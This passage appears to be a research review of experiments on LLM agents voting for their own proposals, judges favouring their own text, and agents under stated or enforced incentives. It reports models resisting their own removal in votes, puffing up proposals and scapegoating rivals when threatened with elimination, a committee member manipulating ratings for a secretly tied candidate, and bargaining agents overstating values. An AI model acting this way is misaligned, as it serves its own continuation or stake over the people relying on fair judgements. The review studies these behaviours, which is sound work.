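That selection is also one reason to be careful when comparing debates with votes. Conformity and obstinacy are measured only when agents disagree, while the self-vote rate that Tian and colleagues report covers every vote, even when the answers agreed. A fairer comparison with obstinacy would be GPT-5's self-vote rate on questions where the answers truly differed, which could be well below 81%.

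Revising and voting are also different tasks. A debate prompt invites the agent to produce something new, and adopting a peer's idea is an obvious way to do that. With the ballot Kaesberg used, the agent picks the best solution from a list and can reply only with a number. If an agent adopts a rival's answer and then votes for its own revised version, as Tian and colleagues' system allows, that would count as conformity in a debate study and as self-voting in a voting study. I suspect this explains some of the contrast.

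The debating agents also got no credit for proposing the winning answer first, because the group's answer was decided by counting final answers. Rewards might therefore explain the self-voting in NomicLaw, where agents played for points, better than they explain GPT-5's.

Model size is a weaker explanation. The models that Choi and colleagues tested are much less capable than GPT-5, and a stronger model may have better grounds for keeping its own answer. But older Llama and Qwen models voted for themselves at high rates in NomicLaw, while relatives of the same models yielded readily in debate, so size alone can't explain both results. Within the debate results, Qwen-32B had a smaller push towards the peer than Qwen-7B on three tasks and a larger one on medicine, so they show no clear trend with size.

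No published study appears to test these explanations on the same models. A direct test would show one model the same pair of conflicting answers twice, asking it once to revise and once to vote. It would repeat this with and without labels, and with and without a prize for the author. Del Giudice and colleagues come closest, because their agents give both an answer and a vote in every round, but the researchers analyse the votes for loyalty to a model family.

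An agent can vote for another agent and still keep its own answer. In one of their logs, a Qwen agent with the correct answer, B, considered voting for itself but chose another Qwen agent, whose answer was C, reasoning that Qwen models are usually reliable. It kept B as its own answer in that round. In the next round, after receiving C from two Qwen agents, it switched to C.

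## Judging experiments: do models rate their own work too highly?

An agent that votes for its own proposal may be responding to the text itself, to its memory of writing the text, or to what it would gain from winning. Judging experiments isolate the effect of the text. A model compares two texts, one of which it wrote in a separate session, and picks the better one. It hasn't taken part in any discussion and gains nothing if its text wins. It usually has no record of writing the text, so "its own text" only means text from the same underlying model.

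### Recognising one's own summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are now about three years old. Each model summarised news articles from two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also contain human-written summaries. The researchers then showed each model one of its own summaries next to one from another source. In separate prompts, they asked which summary was better and which one the model had written, and they used the probability it gave each option as a measure of its confidence.

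They asked each question twice, reversing the order of the summaries the second time, and averaged the results. Reversing the order changed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%.

When shown summaries side by side, all three models picked out their own more often than chance, and GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. When shown only one summary, only GPT-4 could tell authors apart to any useful degree, and even it nearly always answered that it had not written the summary, including when it had. A ballot resembles the first, easier test because it shows several proposals together.

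The models also preferred their own summaries. Panickssery and colleagues showed this without asking people which summaries were better. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with 70% confidence on average. If GPT-3.5 had the same standards and no bias, it would prefer its own with 30% confidence, and the two figures would add up to 100%. In the experiment, the total was above 100% for every pair of models, so either at least one model in each pair overrated itself or the two had different tastes.

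#### Training a model to recognise itself

Next, Panickssery and colleagues used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. Both became more than 90% accurate, and their preference for their own summaries grew. Across the models, this preference rose almost linearly with accuracy.

Better writing probably doesn't explain why the trained models preferred their own summaries, because judges slightly preferred the summaries that models wrote before the training. Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length or readability of texts, answering at random, or always answering "1". These models fell on the same line.

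Some of those points are weak evidence about cause. A model that always answers "1" scores 50% on both questions once the two orders are averaged, whether or not it recognises its own text. Training on self-recognition also made models more decisive when they compared two texts, which can move both scores away from 50% together. The straight line may therefore partly reflect how decisively a model chooses. Panickssery and colleagues do not claim to have proved that recognition causes preference.

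The results for individual summaries are less consistent than the linear trend. For GPT-3.5 on XSUM, training on 500 XSUM articles raised the correlation between recognising a summary and preferring it from 0.41 to 0.74. For Llama 2, the same training lowered it from 0.73 to 0.58.

A test with false labels provides stronger evidence. When the prompt swapped the source labels on the XSUM summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the summary labeled with its own name, even though another author had written it. Labels made no clear difference for CNN/DailyMail summaries or for Llama 2.

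### Familiar text and better text

A model can also prefer its own text without recognising it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) attributes self-preference to familiarity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and its own writing consists largely of words to which it gives a high probability. If a judge rates predictable text more highly, it will favour its own work and also equally predictable work from other sources.

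It is hard to tell whether a model prefers its own text because it recognises the text or because the text is familiar, since the features that make text familiar also make it recognisable. One could compare the model's own text with somebody else's text that is equally predictable to the model. The preference would point to recognition if it remained and to familiarity if it disappeared. The distinction matters for groups because a judge that favours familiar text would also favour a rival whose writing resembled its own.

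The remaining explanation is that the model's own text really is better. Unlike maths problems, news summaries have no answer key, so Panickssery and colleagues could not rule this out for any single choice.

### Judging answers that are right or wrong

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models judge their own answers against those of seven fixed opponents, ranging from a very small Llama model to GPT-4o. The judges came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, all from 2024. The tasks were maths problems, multiple-choice factual questions and short programming exercises. Each judge saw each pair of answers in both orders and could declare a tie. The experimenters also recorded a tie if the judge chose different winners in the two orders.

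Models that solved more problems preferred their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82. This preference was mostly justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, it was correct 96.6% of the time. On the other tasks, the corresponding figures for the largest Qwen and Llama models were between 81% and 89%.

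However, when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and its opponent's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on maths and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models generally did this at a higher rate than weaker ones, though they gave fewer wrong answers.

These results are consistent with each other, as an extreme example shows. Suppose a model is right on 96 of 100 questions where exactly one of the two answers is correct, and it always chooses its own answer without reading the other. Then 96% of its choices are correct, but it also chooses its own answer on all four questions it got wrong. A high share of earned self-preference therefore doesn't show that a judge compared the answers.

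The same problem affects another of the paper's findings, that better solvers are better judges. A judge that always chose its own answer would judge more accurately just by solving more accurately. A judge's choices when its own answer is wrong are more informative, and on maths Qwen2.5-72B chose itself almost automatically in those cases. Tian and colleagues could test GPT-5 this way by counting its self-votes on questions where it was wrong and a rival was right.

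### Swapping in another model's mistake

A judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, and not because the answer is its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a control for this. They took the comparisons in which the judge's own answer was the worse one, kept the better answer, and replaced the judge's answer with one by another model that was also worse. They then measured the difference:

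surplus = probability of choosing its own worse answer − probability of choosing another model's worse answer

A judge that favours its own work should have a positive surplus, while one that is simply confused by the problem should be fooled equally often by its own work and by others' work, for a surplus of zero.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experiments, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues, with more than 37,000 comparisons in total. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference also appeared in the control, which leaves 10.4% as surplus. About half of the combinations of model and task still showed statistically significant self-preference. (The abstract attaches the 89.6% to the results that survived, but this contradicts the rest of the paper.)

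The average conceals large differences between models, all of which date from 2025 or earlier:

| Judge | Task | Chose its own worse answer | Surplus (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Questions of fact | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Questions of fact | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Questions of fact | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Maths | 21.4% | −3.8 |
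| Llama 3.2 3B | Questions of fact | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | XSUM summaries | 50.0% | −19.8 |
| GPT-4 | XSUM summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

The percentages in the third column are average probabilities, which is one reason Qwen2.5-72B's 54.1% on maths differs from the 86% that Chen and colleagues found by counting verdicts.

Some large models still have a substantial surplus. Qwen2.5-72B was about 20 points more likely to choose its own wrong maths answer than another model's, although this estimate rests on only 20 questions. The 10.4% average is low partly because negative surpluses offset positive ones, so it doesn't show that self-preference is negligible in every model.

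GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose their own worse summaries than to choose another model's worse summaries. This casts doubt on whether the original models overrated their summaries, but GPT-5, not people, decided which summaries were worse. The published results also include no judges trained to recognise themselves, so the control doesn't test the training experiment.

#### How good is the control?

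The replacement answer and the judge's own answer are alike only in that both are worse than the opponent's. If the replacement's mistake is more obvious than the judge's, the judge will reject it more often, and the surplus will be too large. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, first with replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, then with replacements from models of similar overall accuracy. Both versions agreed with the main results but had wider margins of error.

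The version with identical wrong answers matters most for self-voting, because an agent's earlier working can lead it to favor any text that reaches the same answer. The experimenters compared two texts with the same mistake to separate belief in an answer from preference for the text that presents it.

The control could also be too strict. If a replacement comes from a model closely related to the judge, or just reads like the judge's own writing, the judge may favour it for much the same reason that it favours its own text. Subtracting that preference would hide part of the bias. The surplus also can't distinguish recognition from familiarity, because a judge's own text is usually more familiar to it than the replacement is.

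Roytburg and colleagues also measured how evenly each judge divided its probability between the two answers. A judge that was uncertain when one of the two was its own tended to be uncertain when another model's wrong answer replaced it (correlation 0.85). This supports the idea that difficult questions cause much of the apparent self-preference. But a 70–30 split is equally uncertain whichever answer gets the 70, so this measure can't show which answer the judge favours.

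The choice of remedy depends on whether the cause is confusion or favouritism. Hiding authors' names could at best remove the favouritism, because a judge that is fooled by any plausible mistake will be fooled by anonymous ones too. More reasoning might help with confusion. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out long reasoning before giving a verdict. But with the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from step-by-step reasoning, and Qwen models tended to show more self-preference.

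### Altering the judge's internal activity

Experimenters can also try to suppress self-preference inside the model. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it works, without retraining it. They built some vectors by recording the activity of Llama 3.1 8B during biased and unbiased judgements, averaging each set, and subtracting one average from the other. They built others by adjusting the numbers step by step until the model's biased verdicts changed.

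The judge compared its own XSUM summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three other models voted on which summary was really better, so each of the judge's choices fell into one of three groups: unearned self-preference, earned self-preference, or a correct choice of the rival's summary. The experimenters then counted how many choices in each group each method reversed. A good method would reverse all the unearned self-preferences and leave the other choices alone:

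| Method | Unearned self-preferences reversed | Earned self-preferences reversed | Correct choices of the rival reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, authors named | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Adjusted vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Adjusted vector, authors named | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Further training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The 97% is less impressive alongside the other columns. A rule that always chose the rival's summary would score 100%, 100% and 0%, and the averaged vectors come close to that. They seem to make the judge vote against itself, much as a ban on self-votes would, rather than make it fairer.

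If each of the three groups had 100 choices, the adjusted vector with hidden authors would correct 97 choices and spoil 97. The averaged vector with hidden authors would correct 97 and spoil 110. Further training would correct 49 and spoil 19, for a net gain of 30. This comparison may overstate the benefit of training, because Barzdukas and colleagues trained the model on examples from all three groups. A written reminder about self-preference bias corrected none of the unearned choices.

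The experiment covers one small model and mainly one task. It does show that experimenters can change a judge's preference for its own text without telling it who wrote what. But the most effective vectors also reversed many of the judge's justified preferences for its own text, so they did not isolate a bias that experimenters could remove without harming its judgement.

### From a judge to a voter

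Self-preference, as these experiments measure it, can't explain high self-vote rates in same-model groups. If Llama2 favors text in its own style, that preference applies equally to all five proposals in a group of five Llama2 agents. The average self-vote rate would still be 20%, as the earlier argument about identical copies shows. Llama2's 87% self-vote rate in the law-making game must have come from something that distinguished one copy from another, such as its memory of its own argument, a label telling it which proposal was its own, or the points it stood to gain.

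In a mixed-model group, only one proposal is in each model's own style, so self-preference can raise the self-vote rate. If self-preference were the main cause of self-voting, rates should be higher in mixed groups than in same-model ones. In NomicLaw, Hota and Jokinen found higher rates in same-model groups. Self-preference could still be a cause of GPT-5's self-votes in its mixed group, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of group in NomicLaw.

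A voter usually also has a record of writing the proposal, which a judge lacks. Gemma changed its answer much less often when it could see that answer, and it mattered that the answer was labelled as its own. Judging experiments leave this influence out, so they may underestimate self-voting. Discussion can reduce self-voting by giving the voter reasons to prefer a rival's proposal. Since a judge wins nothing, its verdicts can't show how an agent would vote if it had something to win.

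The measures also differ, because the surplus of Roytburg and colleagues covers only comparisons the judge should have lost, while a self-vote rate covers every ballot. A model that is usually right could have a surplus of 20 points and still cast mostly sound self-votes.

### Models that rank one another

A group of judges offers a closer parallel to a ballot. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, had six models from 2024, three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models, answer the same questions. Each model then ranked all six answers, including its own, in random order and without names. The experimenters scored the models in four ways:

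- In self-ranking, a model's score is the place it gives itself.
- In peer ranking, its score is the average place that the other five give it.
- In joint ranking with self-rankings, the system combines all six complete rankings into one.
- In joint ranking without self-rankings, the system ignores the place each model gives itself but keeps its ranking of the other five.

The joint rankings use the Kemeny–Young method, which selects the order that contradicts the fewest of the voters' pairwise comparisons. If two voters rank three answers A, B, C and a third ranks them B, C, A, the joint ranking is A, B, C. It contradicts only two comparisons, both by the third voter, who put B and C above A.

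#### How generous were the self-rankings?

In 16 of 18 cases (six models on three sets of questions), models ranked themselves higher on average than their peers ranked them. The effect was small, at about a third of a place or less when averaged across the six models. If the six judges all agreed on the order, or all ranked at random, the average place models gave themselves would be 3.5. It was 3.14 on general questions, 3.25 on maths and 3.16 on Chinese-language questions.

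The models differed in how generously they ranked themselves. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus ranked themselves between 0.7 and 1.05 places higher than their peers did on all three sets, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked itself 0.67 places lower than its peers did on maths.

Poor judgement, rather than favouritism, could explain some of this. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad will place every model near 3.5 on average, including itself, so a weak model will seem to overrate itself and a strong one to underrate itself. Sonnet's maths result fits this explanation, since its peers put it at 2.55 and it put itself at 3.22. Haiku's general result doesn't, because its peers put it at 3.93 and it put itself at 3.02, well past 3.5.

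#### Leaving out self-rankings

Leaving self-rankings out of the joint ranking changed most models' average places only slightly, and Gao and colleagues conclude that combining rankings greatly reduces the influence of self-preference. On maths, however, excluding self-rankings changed which model came first. With them included, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o led with an average place of 2.25, against Sonnet's 2.37. Without them, GPT-4o fell to 2.51 and Sonnet led at 2.33. Even a small amount of self-preference can therefore decide a close contest if a group has to choose a single winner.

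The experimenters compared all four methods with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. Self-ranking agreed with people least and varied most from question to question. Joint ranking agreed best when it included self-rankings, but it did about as well without them.

On general questions, the joint ranking had an average correlation of 0.37 with the human ranking, while the six individual judges' averages ranged from 0.02 to 0.31. These figures are all low, partly because Chatbot Arena ranks models overall and its voters never saw these answers. A judge that rightly praised a weak model's one excellent answer would therefore appear to disagree with people.

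The ballot format probably explains why self-rankings did so little harm. A model that ranks itself first still has to order the other five answers, and that order helps the group. An agent that casts its only vote for itself gives the group no information about the other proposals. Gao and colleagues' finding therefore supports using ranked ballots more than it supports ignoring self-votes under plurality voting.

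### Agents that vote on who caused a failure

Agents in *POIROT* vote on what caused a failure in their own system, and they may name themselves. This reverses the usual situation, because a self-promoting agent has a reason not to vote for itself. Unlike most judges, these agents also have a record of what they did.

The experimenters planted faults in two systems, a team of three agents planning therapy for children with cerebral palsy and a team of twelve making investment decisions. They also used 121 failures from an existing collection. Each agent reviewed its own conduct and that of the other agents, then privately marked every component it blamed, or none. The experimenters told agents to admit their own mistakes where necessary and did not penalize them for doing so.

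The rule for adding up the votes assumes that an agent knows its own conduct best. A vote in which an agent blames only itself has a weight of 0.75. In the investment team, which has 15 components that could be at fault, a vote that blames one other component has a weight of about 0.68, so self-blame counts for more instead of being discarded. No group decision changed when the experimenters gave every vote the same weight, so comparing the two weightings can't show whether confessions are more reliable than accusations.

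In the most successful version, each agent reviews the record alone and then votes without reading the others' reviews. This was more accurate than a single outside judge in all nine pairings of model and test, and significantly so in eight. With GPT-OSS 120B, a 2025 model, the investment team found the planted fault 83.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for an outside judge using the same model.

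Part of the improvement came from more cautious voting. Before reviewing their own conduct, investment agents running on the smaller GPT-OSS 20B each blamed an average of 7.6 of the 15 components. Afterwards the average was 0.5, and more than half of the agents blamed none. Unlike NomicLaw's agents, these agents could abstain when they had no clear evidence, so they did not dilute the votes of those that had some.

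These results do not show that agents judged themselves fairly, because the group could identify the culprit from the other agents' votes alone. The paper reports how many votes were exactly right, included the culprit, or blamed nobody, but it does not report the culprit's own vote separately, so it is unknown how often a guilty agent names itself.

The experimenters have released their logs, so others could calculate it:

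self-accusation rate = cases in which the faulty agent blames itself ÷ all cases with a faulty agent

How often a faulty agent blames itself should be compared with the share of other agents that blame it in the same cases, just as self-votes are compared with peer support. If the other agents blamed it much more often than it blamed itself, that would suggest that it was biased in its own favour or that its fault was harder for it to see.

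The group's verdict can't replace this measure, as one of the planted faults shows. The investment team's "Bull Researcher" is supposed to argue for buying a stock, but in this scenario it undermined its own case. Under the full procedure, in which agents also question one another, the team identified it as the agent at fault in only 3 of 51 runs. That result doesn't show whether the Bull Researcher denied any fault or admitted one and was outvoted by its eleven colleagues.

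## Experiments that change what agents stand to gain or lose

In *POIROT* and NomicLaw, the stakes were the same for every agent. In the experiments below, researchers gave agents more to gain or lose. These experiments measure self-promotion, ratings, offers or votes on an agent's own removal. None compares the number of self-votes with and without a reward, which would directly test whether stakes affect self-voting.

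The word "incentive" covers three different things in this work:

- A stated reward is a promise or threat in the prompt, such as points for winning, that the software never acts on.
- An instruction to win tells the agent what to aim for, such as the highest payoff for its own side.
- A real consequence is something the software carries out. For example, an agent that loses a vote drops out and can't act in later rounds.

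NomicLaw's points were close to a stated reward, because the software kept score but agents couldn't exchange the points for anything. Self-votes are hardest to interpret when an experimenter tells agents to win, because developers train language models to follow instructions and the agents may only be obeying.

### Told that the losers will be removed

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of threatening agents with a penalty for losing. Four 2025 models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) worked on a task together, each making a new proposal in every round. In the contest version, the experimenters told the agents that only one could win, that an agent could win only if an evaluator adopted its proposal, and that the loser would receive no benefits and leave the platform for good. They also told the agents that completing the task came first.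 The ordinary version was a debate without the contest rules.

Ma and colleagues describe what an agent aims for as a weighted sum:

goal = λ₁ × success at the task + λ₂ × success against rivals

In ordinary debate, λ₂ is zero. The experimenters changed the wording of the prompt and did not measure either weight, so the formula is only a way of thinking about the experiment.

A language model then rated the agents' proposals from 0 to 4 on four behaviours:

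- Puffery is inflated praise for one's own proposal or ability that nobody could check.
- Aggressiveness is belittling opponents or dismissing their ideas as inferior.
- Incendiary tone is language meant to stir up fear, anger or urgency.
- Sycophancy is excessive flattery of a judge or of other agents.

The overall "over-competition" score is almost exactly the average of the four ratings. In the contest, it rose from 0.25 to 1.15 on research questions (writing research proposals), from 0.27 to 1.18 on persuasion (writing short essays on social issues), and from 0.07 to 0.19 on factual search (looking for the answer to a difficult query).

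Puffery is the rating closest to self-promotion, and it rose further than the average, which sycophancy held down by staying low throughout:

| Puffery (0–4) | Research questions | Persuasion | Factual search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Contest | 2.62 | 1.80 | 0.44 |
| Contest with a fair judge | 1.76 | 1.14 | 0.19 |
| Contest with peer voting | 1.69 | 1.03 | – |

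Ma and colleagues conclude that competition has a much stronger effect on open-ended tasks. This is true of the absolute scores, but puffery grew by a similar factor, between 3.5 and 4, on all three tasks. A short factual answer probably leaves little room for puffery under any conditions.

The agents' claims were also less reliable in the contest. When the experimenters checked individual claims against search results, the research proposals scored 0.28 out of 1 in ordinary debate and 0.10 in the contest. The score for persuasive essays fell from 0.50 to 0.26.

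The contest prompt combined several changes, so it is unclear whether agents responded to the single prize, the threat of removal or the talk of winning and losing. The puffery rating also covers more than self-promotion. Its instructions include grandiose descriptions of any "concept, product, or idea", so an agent could score highly for overselling its topic without comparing itself to anyone. In one published example, an agent exaggerates its proposal without boasting about itself, saying that the proposed privacy software would make any application ten times faster while adding military-grade encryption.

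#### Feedback from a judge or from rivals

The fair judge took no part in the debate. After each round, it scored every proposal on criteria such as feasibility and novelty and listed its drawbacks. This reversed about half of the rise in puffery on the two open-ended tasks and three-quarters of it on factual search. Puffery on the open-ended tasks was still more than twice as high as in ordinary debate.

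Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge may have reduced puffery by turning the agents' attention back to the task. But they did not add a judge to the ordinary debate, so the judge's criticism might lower puffery even when agents aren't competing. With the judge present, puffery fell, but accuracy on factual search also fell, from 0.20 to 0.10.

With peer voting, each agent voted for the worst of its peers' proposals, and the agent with the most votes left the debate. This made the threat of removal real. Puffery fell by about as much as it did with the fair judge, although enforcing the threat might be expected to increase puffery if fear of removal were its main cause. The comparison does not isolate the effect of enforcing the threat, because the votes also gave agents feedback and the agents that left no longer counted toward the average.

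Claude Opus 4 was eliminated first in every debate on research questions, while o3 won 52% of them and Gemini 46%. Ma and colleagues believe the agents voted mainly on quality, because the models rank in a similar order on LMArena, a public leaderboard. However, the agents' explanations of their votes became more strategic. A language model rated them for scapegoating, which means voting against a proposal to protect oneself and not because it seems the worst. On research questions, this rating rose from 0.04 in the first round to 0.48 in the third, again on a scale of 0 to 4. The rating for expressing a wish to win rose from 0.09 to 0.97.

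Part of that increase may be due to how few agents remained by the third vote. The published survival times imply that one agent left in each round, so usually only two remained. Each could then name only the other's proposal as the worst, which amounted to voting for its own.

#### Self-promotion without self-votes

Agents in this study did not vote for a winner, so it has no data on self-voting. Ma and colleagues also ran the contest with ten models, and GPT-5 was among the more restrained, along with ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2. Yet GPT-5 voted mostly for its own answers in the experiment by Tian and colleagues. The two results suggest that a model that boasts little can still vote for itself often, though the tasks and prompts were too different for a firm comparison.

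Agents' views on whether they deserved to lose differed sharply between small and large groups. After each debate, Ma and colleagues told every agent once that it had won and once that it had lost, whatever the real result, and asked whether it accepted the outcome. In groups of four, agents told they had lost accepted their removal at least 98% of the time. In groups of ten, the same four models accepted it at most 8% of the time and otherwise named another participant who deserved removal more. An agent with nine rivals is more likely to find one worse than itself, but the larger groups also received a more detailed questionnaire, which may have caused some of the difference.

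### A committee member with an undisclosed tie

An agent may promote its own proposal because it wrote the proposal or because it gains if the proposal wins. One of the six tasks in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) rules out authorship as a cause. A committee of five agents rates four candidates for a job, a grant or something similar, and one member has a secret tie to one of the candidates. That member wrote none of the candidates' profiles, so any favouritism must come from the tie or from its instructions.

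The members first rate the candidates in private on a scale of 0 to 20, then hold two rounds of discussion and rate them again. The main measure comes from the private ratings made before the discussion:

rating bias = member's rating of its favoured candidate − its rating of candidates of a similar standard

The main measure compares candidates rather than committee members. Comparing the interested member's ratings with those of its four neutral colleagues would be closer to the comparison between self-votes and peer support.

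Zaman and colleagues varied the instructions, the incentive and the difficulty. The instructions ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it. The incentive had three levels: no mention of a reward, points if the favoured candidate ranked near the top, and a statement that the member's performance depended mainly on that candidate winning. Difficulty depended on the favoured candidate's quality, and in the hardest cases that candidate was weaker than all three rivals.

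The results show how steeply the bias changed with each factor, averaged over six models:

| Factor | Average size of slope |
|---|---|
| Quality of the favoured candidate | 0.603 |
| Instructions | 0.327 |
| Incentive | 0.181 |

Candidate quality therefore mattered more than three times as much as the incentive, and instructions nearly twice as much. The averages count increases and decreases in bias alike, and they would be above zero even if every slope were just noise. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, at least, the paper reports that bias rose as the incentive became stronger.

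Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the most extreme bias. When the instructions permitted manipulation, its bias averaged 19.7 points out of a possible 20, so it must have given its favoured candidate nearly full marks and similar candidates almost none. These first ratings did not directly help the candidate win, because the committee chooses from the final ratings. Gemini may have treated every rating as if it affected the choice.

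(The age of two of the models is uncertain. The paper calls them GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its list of software identifiers gives GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2.)

#### Does a stated reward change anything?

Zaman and colleagues conclude that merely stating an incentive in a prompt has no effect on behaviour, but their committee result is evidence against this. In four of their tasks, the incentive was only stated in the prompt, and the slopes were small, between 0.010 and 0.079. They count the committee's incentive as "binding" because the favoured candidate could win or lose, but their appendix describes it as verbal, with no change to the underlying reward at any level. The committee ratings therefore changed with a reward that existed only in the prompt.

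The strength of this evidence is unclear because the paper warns against comparing slope sizes between tasks. It is safer to compare results within the committee, where the stated reward had some effect but less than the instructions did. If the same were true of voting, removing NomicLaw's points might lower the self-vote rate less than telling agents to choose the best proposal would.

Only their bargaining task built the incentive into the payoffs. Two agents divided 100 tokens in proportion to the values they declared, and an agent that overstated its value could gain tokens but faced a penalty. When the penalty was large enough to make overstating a losing strategy, five of the six models almost stopped doing it. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model that did not reason at length before acting, hardly changed. A similar difference could also explain part of the gap between Gemma3 and Llama3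 in NomicLaw.

### Told whose interests to pursue

An experimenter can also ask an agent to vote as if it had a particular interest, without giving it anything to gain or lose. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, both long superseded, and compared the models' votes with those of 180 university students. The voters chose among 24 projects for the city of Zurich, with a budget of 60,000 Swiss francs for the projects. The projects differed in district, cost and type (nature, culture or transport).

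Yang and colleagues prompted the models to choose projects out of personal interest. A model has no home district, so it has little to base such a choice on. They therefore gave some agents personas drawn from the students' survey answers. One agent was a student from the north of the city with a strong preference for transport and no concern about cost.

Personas brought the models' choices closer to the students' and reduced some of the distortions caused by the voting method and the order of the projects. The personas contained preferences that the students had reported, so this is not surprising. The experimenters gave the agents these interests and told them to act on them, so an agent that votes for transport projects in the north may look self-interested when it is following instructions.

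The study can't show whether people vote for their own proposals as often as models do, because neither the students nor the models had written any of the projects. Measuring a human self-vote rate would require people to write proposals and vote under the same rules as the agents.

#### Proposers that asked for too much

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups and were each told to get the best payoff for their group. One copy, the proposer, put one of four plans to a vote. Unless all three voted yes, every group received a lower fallback payoff.

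In one game, the fallback paid the proposer's group 41 points and the other two groups 42 each. These were the proposer's options:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by the second group | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Chosen by the proposer | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Alternative compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer chose the plan that would have given its own group 77 points. The second group would have lost nine points under that plan, so its representative voted no. The proposer's group received 41 points, less than it would have received under either compromise.

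This was typical of the 60 games. The proposer put forward a plan that benefited everyone in only six of them, even though the representative who stood to lose had asked for such a plan every time. When Ali repeated the same games but showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. The payoffs, the rules and the reminder that all three had to vote yes stayed the same, so the proposers' behaviour changed without a change in their incentives. Even then they did no better than chance, since two of the four plans benefited everyone and a random choice would have picked one of them in about 30 games.

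Ali does not report the proposers' own votes separately, but some can be inferred. All 37 offers that benefited everyone passed, and they needed three yes votes, so the proposer must have voted for its own plan each time. It also did so in the example above. These votes don't show whether proposers were attached to their own proposals, because the plans gave the proposer's group more than the fallback, and an agent following its instructions would have voted yes whoever had chosen the plan.

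The other representatives voted in line with their payoffs just as consistently. They approved every offer that helped all three groups, and the losing group's representative rejected all 83 offers that would have reduced its group's points. Ali had selected the model partly for this behaviour, using a test that included voting against losing offers. A smaller model failed the test, so other models may vote less consistently.

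The voting rule also affects how far a proposer can pursue its own interest. In earlier games with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule when the groups' interests conflicted, and each of the 15 left one group worse off. Under unanimity, only two of 24 passed, and both benefited everyone. A proposer that votes for its own plan needs just one more vote under majority rule with three voters, so it can ignore the third group.

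### Removal that takes effect

In Rehm's fishery, agents can lose their place in the game. Of the 701 bills that could remove members, 689 stated a general rule instead of naming anyone, and the trial run before the vote sometimes showed that the rule would apply to its own author.

The following figures come from games in which the lake could not feed all five agents. They give the share of authors who voted for their own removal bill:

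| | Preview named only others | Preview named the author |
|---|---|---|
| Without extended reasoning | 66% (39 of 59) | 19% (14 of 74) |
| With extended reasoning | 94% (44 of 47) | 39% (18 of 46) |

The prospect of removal cut authors' support for their own bills by about 50 percentage points, whether or not the model used extended reasoning, which means working through a problem at length before acting. Extended reasoning made authors more willing to pass their bills, including those that would remove them.

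Authors still supported their own bills much more than other agents in the same position did. When a bill would have spared them, 66% of authors voted yes, compared with 18% of all agents. When it would have removed them, 19% of authors voted yes, compared with 6% of all agents. (The bills behind the author figures and those behind the all-agent figures overlap heavily but may not be identical.) Authors may have been attached to their own work, or they may have written bills that they already thought necessary.

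The table may overstate the effect of self-interest, because bills that would have expelled their own authors may also have been harsher. Most removal bills in the standard games would have expelled at least two agents, and a bill that expels four of the five is more likely to include its author than one that expels a single agent. An author could have rejected such a bill because it was too severe, rather than to protect itself.

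#### The same law with a different name

Rehm avoided this problem in a second test by changing only the name of the person the law would remove. An agent called Alex voted on a law, written by another agent, that would remove one member. Agents approved the law 50% of the time when it removed somebody else and 15% of the time when it removed Alex. The 35-point drop must come from the voter's own stake, since the law was equally severe in both versions and the voter had not written it.

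Each vote in this test was a single request to a model, with no later rounds, so no agent was actually removed. Describing a loss was enough to produce a large drop. A language model has only text to go on when it votes, so it can respond to an enforced removal only if the text makes that removal apparent.

Rehm also added short notes to the prompt. One described cooperation and sacrifice for the community as virtues. Another told the agent to put its own survival above any claim about the common good. The approval rates below combine eight models:

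| Note | Removing another agent | Removing the voter | Removing the voter when the lake can't feed five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% | 33.8% |
| Duty to the community | 56.2% | 51.2% | 91.2% |
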